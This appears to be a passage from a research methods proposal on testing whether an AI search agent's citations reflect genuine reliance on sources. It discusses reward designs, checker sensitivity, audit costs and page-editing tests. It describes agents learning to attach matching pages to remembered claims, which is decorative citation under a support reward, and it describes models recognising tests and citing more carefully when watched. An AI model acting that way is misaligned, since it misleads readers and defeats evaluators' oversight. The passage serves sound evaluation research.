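The margins of error don't account for random variation between training runs, so the researchers train each copy three times. If the unchecked-approval runs scored 79, 80 and 81 percent for support, and the answer-only runs scored 87, 88 and 89, the reward would be a convincing explanation for the gap. If the unchecked-approval runs scored 71, 79 and 90, their average would still be 80, but the evidence would be much weaker.

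The checker catches 77 percent of the seeded errors overall: 29 of 30 claims with no evidence, 102 of 120 with a changed fact or phrase, and 54 of 90 that stretch, narrow or go partly beyond the source. If 60 percent of errors in the real answers belong to the last group and 20 percent to each of the others, the weighted sensitivity is 72 percent. A test that only swapped in irrelevant pages would have given a sensitivity of 97 percent.

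The judged-support copy looks best until the reliance results come in. These are the 330 tested claims for that copy and the answer-only copy:

| | Answer-only: reliance shown | Answer-only: not shown | Judged support: reliance shown | Judged support: not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source supports the claim** | 200 | 90 | 160 | 150 |
| **Source does not** | 15 | 25 | 8 | 12 |

Support rises from 88 to 94 percent, while the share of claims with both support and shown reliance falls from 61 to 48 percent. This would fit a model that has learned to find matching pages for claims it already remembers. An average of the support and reliance rates would fall from 77 to 72 percent, hiding that the two rates moved in opposite directions.

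The control removals meet the reliance rule for only seven of the 330 claims in the answer-only copy, so false alarms explain little of its reliance rate. The 115 claims without shown reliance need a closer check. Suppose 60 of them contain a value that the researchers can alter. The agent follows the altered page in 45 cases, repeats the old value and still cites the page in ten, and points out the conflict in five. Only the ten that repeat the old value are clear cases of citation without reliance.

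### Cost

Reading the sources takes the most time. Auditing five models means checking 8,250 claims, which takes 2,750 hours if two raters each spend ten minutes on every claim. Auditing only the answer-only and unchecked-approval copies would take 1,100 hours and still answer the main question about learned decoration.

The approval experiment is cheaper, but raters who must open the sources need proper pay. Ding and colleagues paid participants two dollars for a session that took a median of 17 minutes, about seven dollars an hour. Careful reading takes longer, and underpaid raters have a reason to click through the pages without reading them.

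The reliance tests take up to 9,900 reruns per model. Khan and Bhuyan scored 36,690 test records from 7-billion-parameter models on free hardware, but their models each read only five short passages. Rerunning long searches on a large commercial agent would cost far more. A smaller team could save money by testing fewer claims, but it should keep the unedited runs, because the other results mean little without them.

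### Changing web pages

A page may change between the agent's search and the audit. The researchers should save each page as the agent received it and use that copy for the ratings and reruns. Otherwise, a rater might blame the agent for a figure that the site has since corrected.

Readers see the live page, though, so a saved copy can make citations look more useful than they are. Raters could check a sample of the live links a month later and report how many still support their claims. Training and testing on saved pages also leave out some of what a deployed agent does, such as responding to news that appeared an hour ago.

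### Models that recognise the test

A capable model may detect an edited page. When Abbas and colleagues altered values, the largest model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, reported the false value, gave the true one and flagged a problem with the source in 25.7 percent of records. None of the five smaller models did this in more than 1 percent. The automatic scoring initially discarded these answers because they contained both values. These answers need their own category, since a model that alerts the reader to a conflict isn't citing decoratively.

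The size of the change also matters. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the 7-billion-parameter model kept the original value in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 16.3 percent when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. Small, plausible changes are harder to notice and closer to the conflicts that agents find on the web.

A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and so cite more carefully. The researchers can compare the number and quality of citations in edited and unedited runs, excluding citations for the claim under test. They can also ask another model to pick the edited page from a pair. If it does much better than chance, the edits are too obvious. The removal test avoids part of the problem because it adds no false statement, and the audit changes nothing the agent reads.

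If researchers use the planting test during training, as Khan and Bhuyan suggest, they would need a different test to measure the result, because the model may only have learned to ignore stray text.
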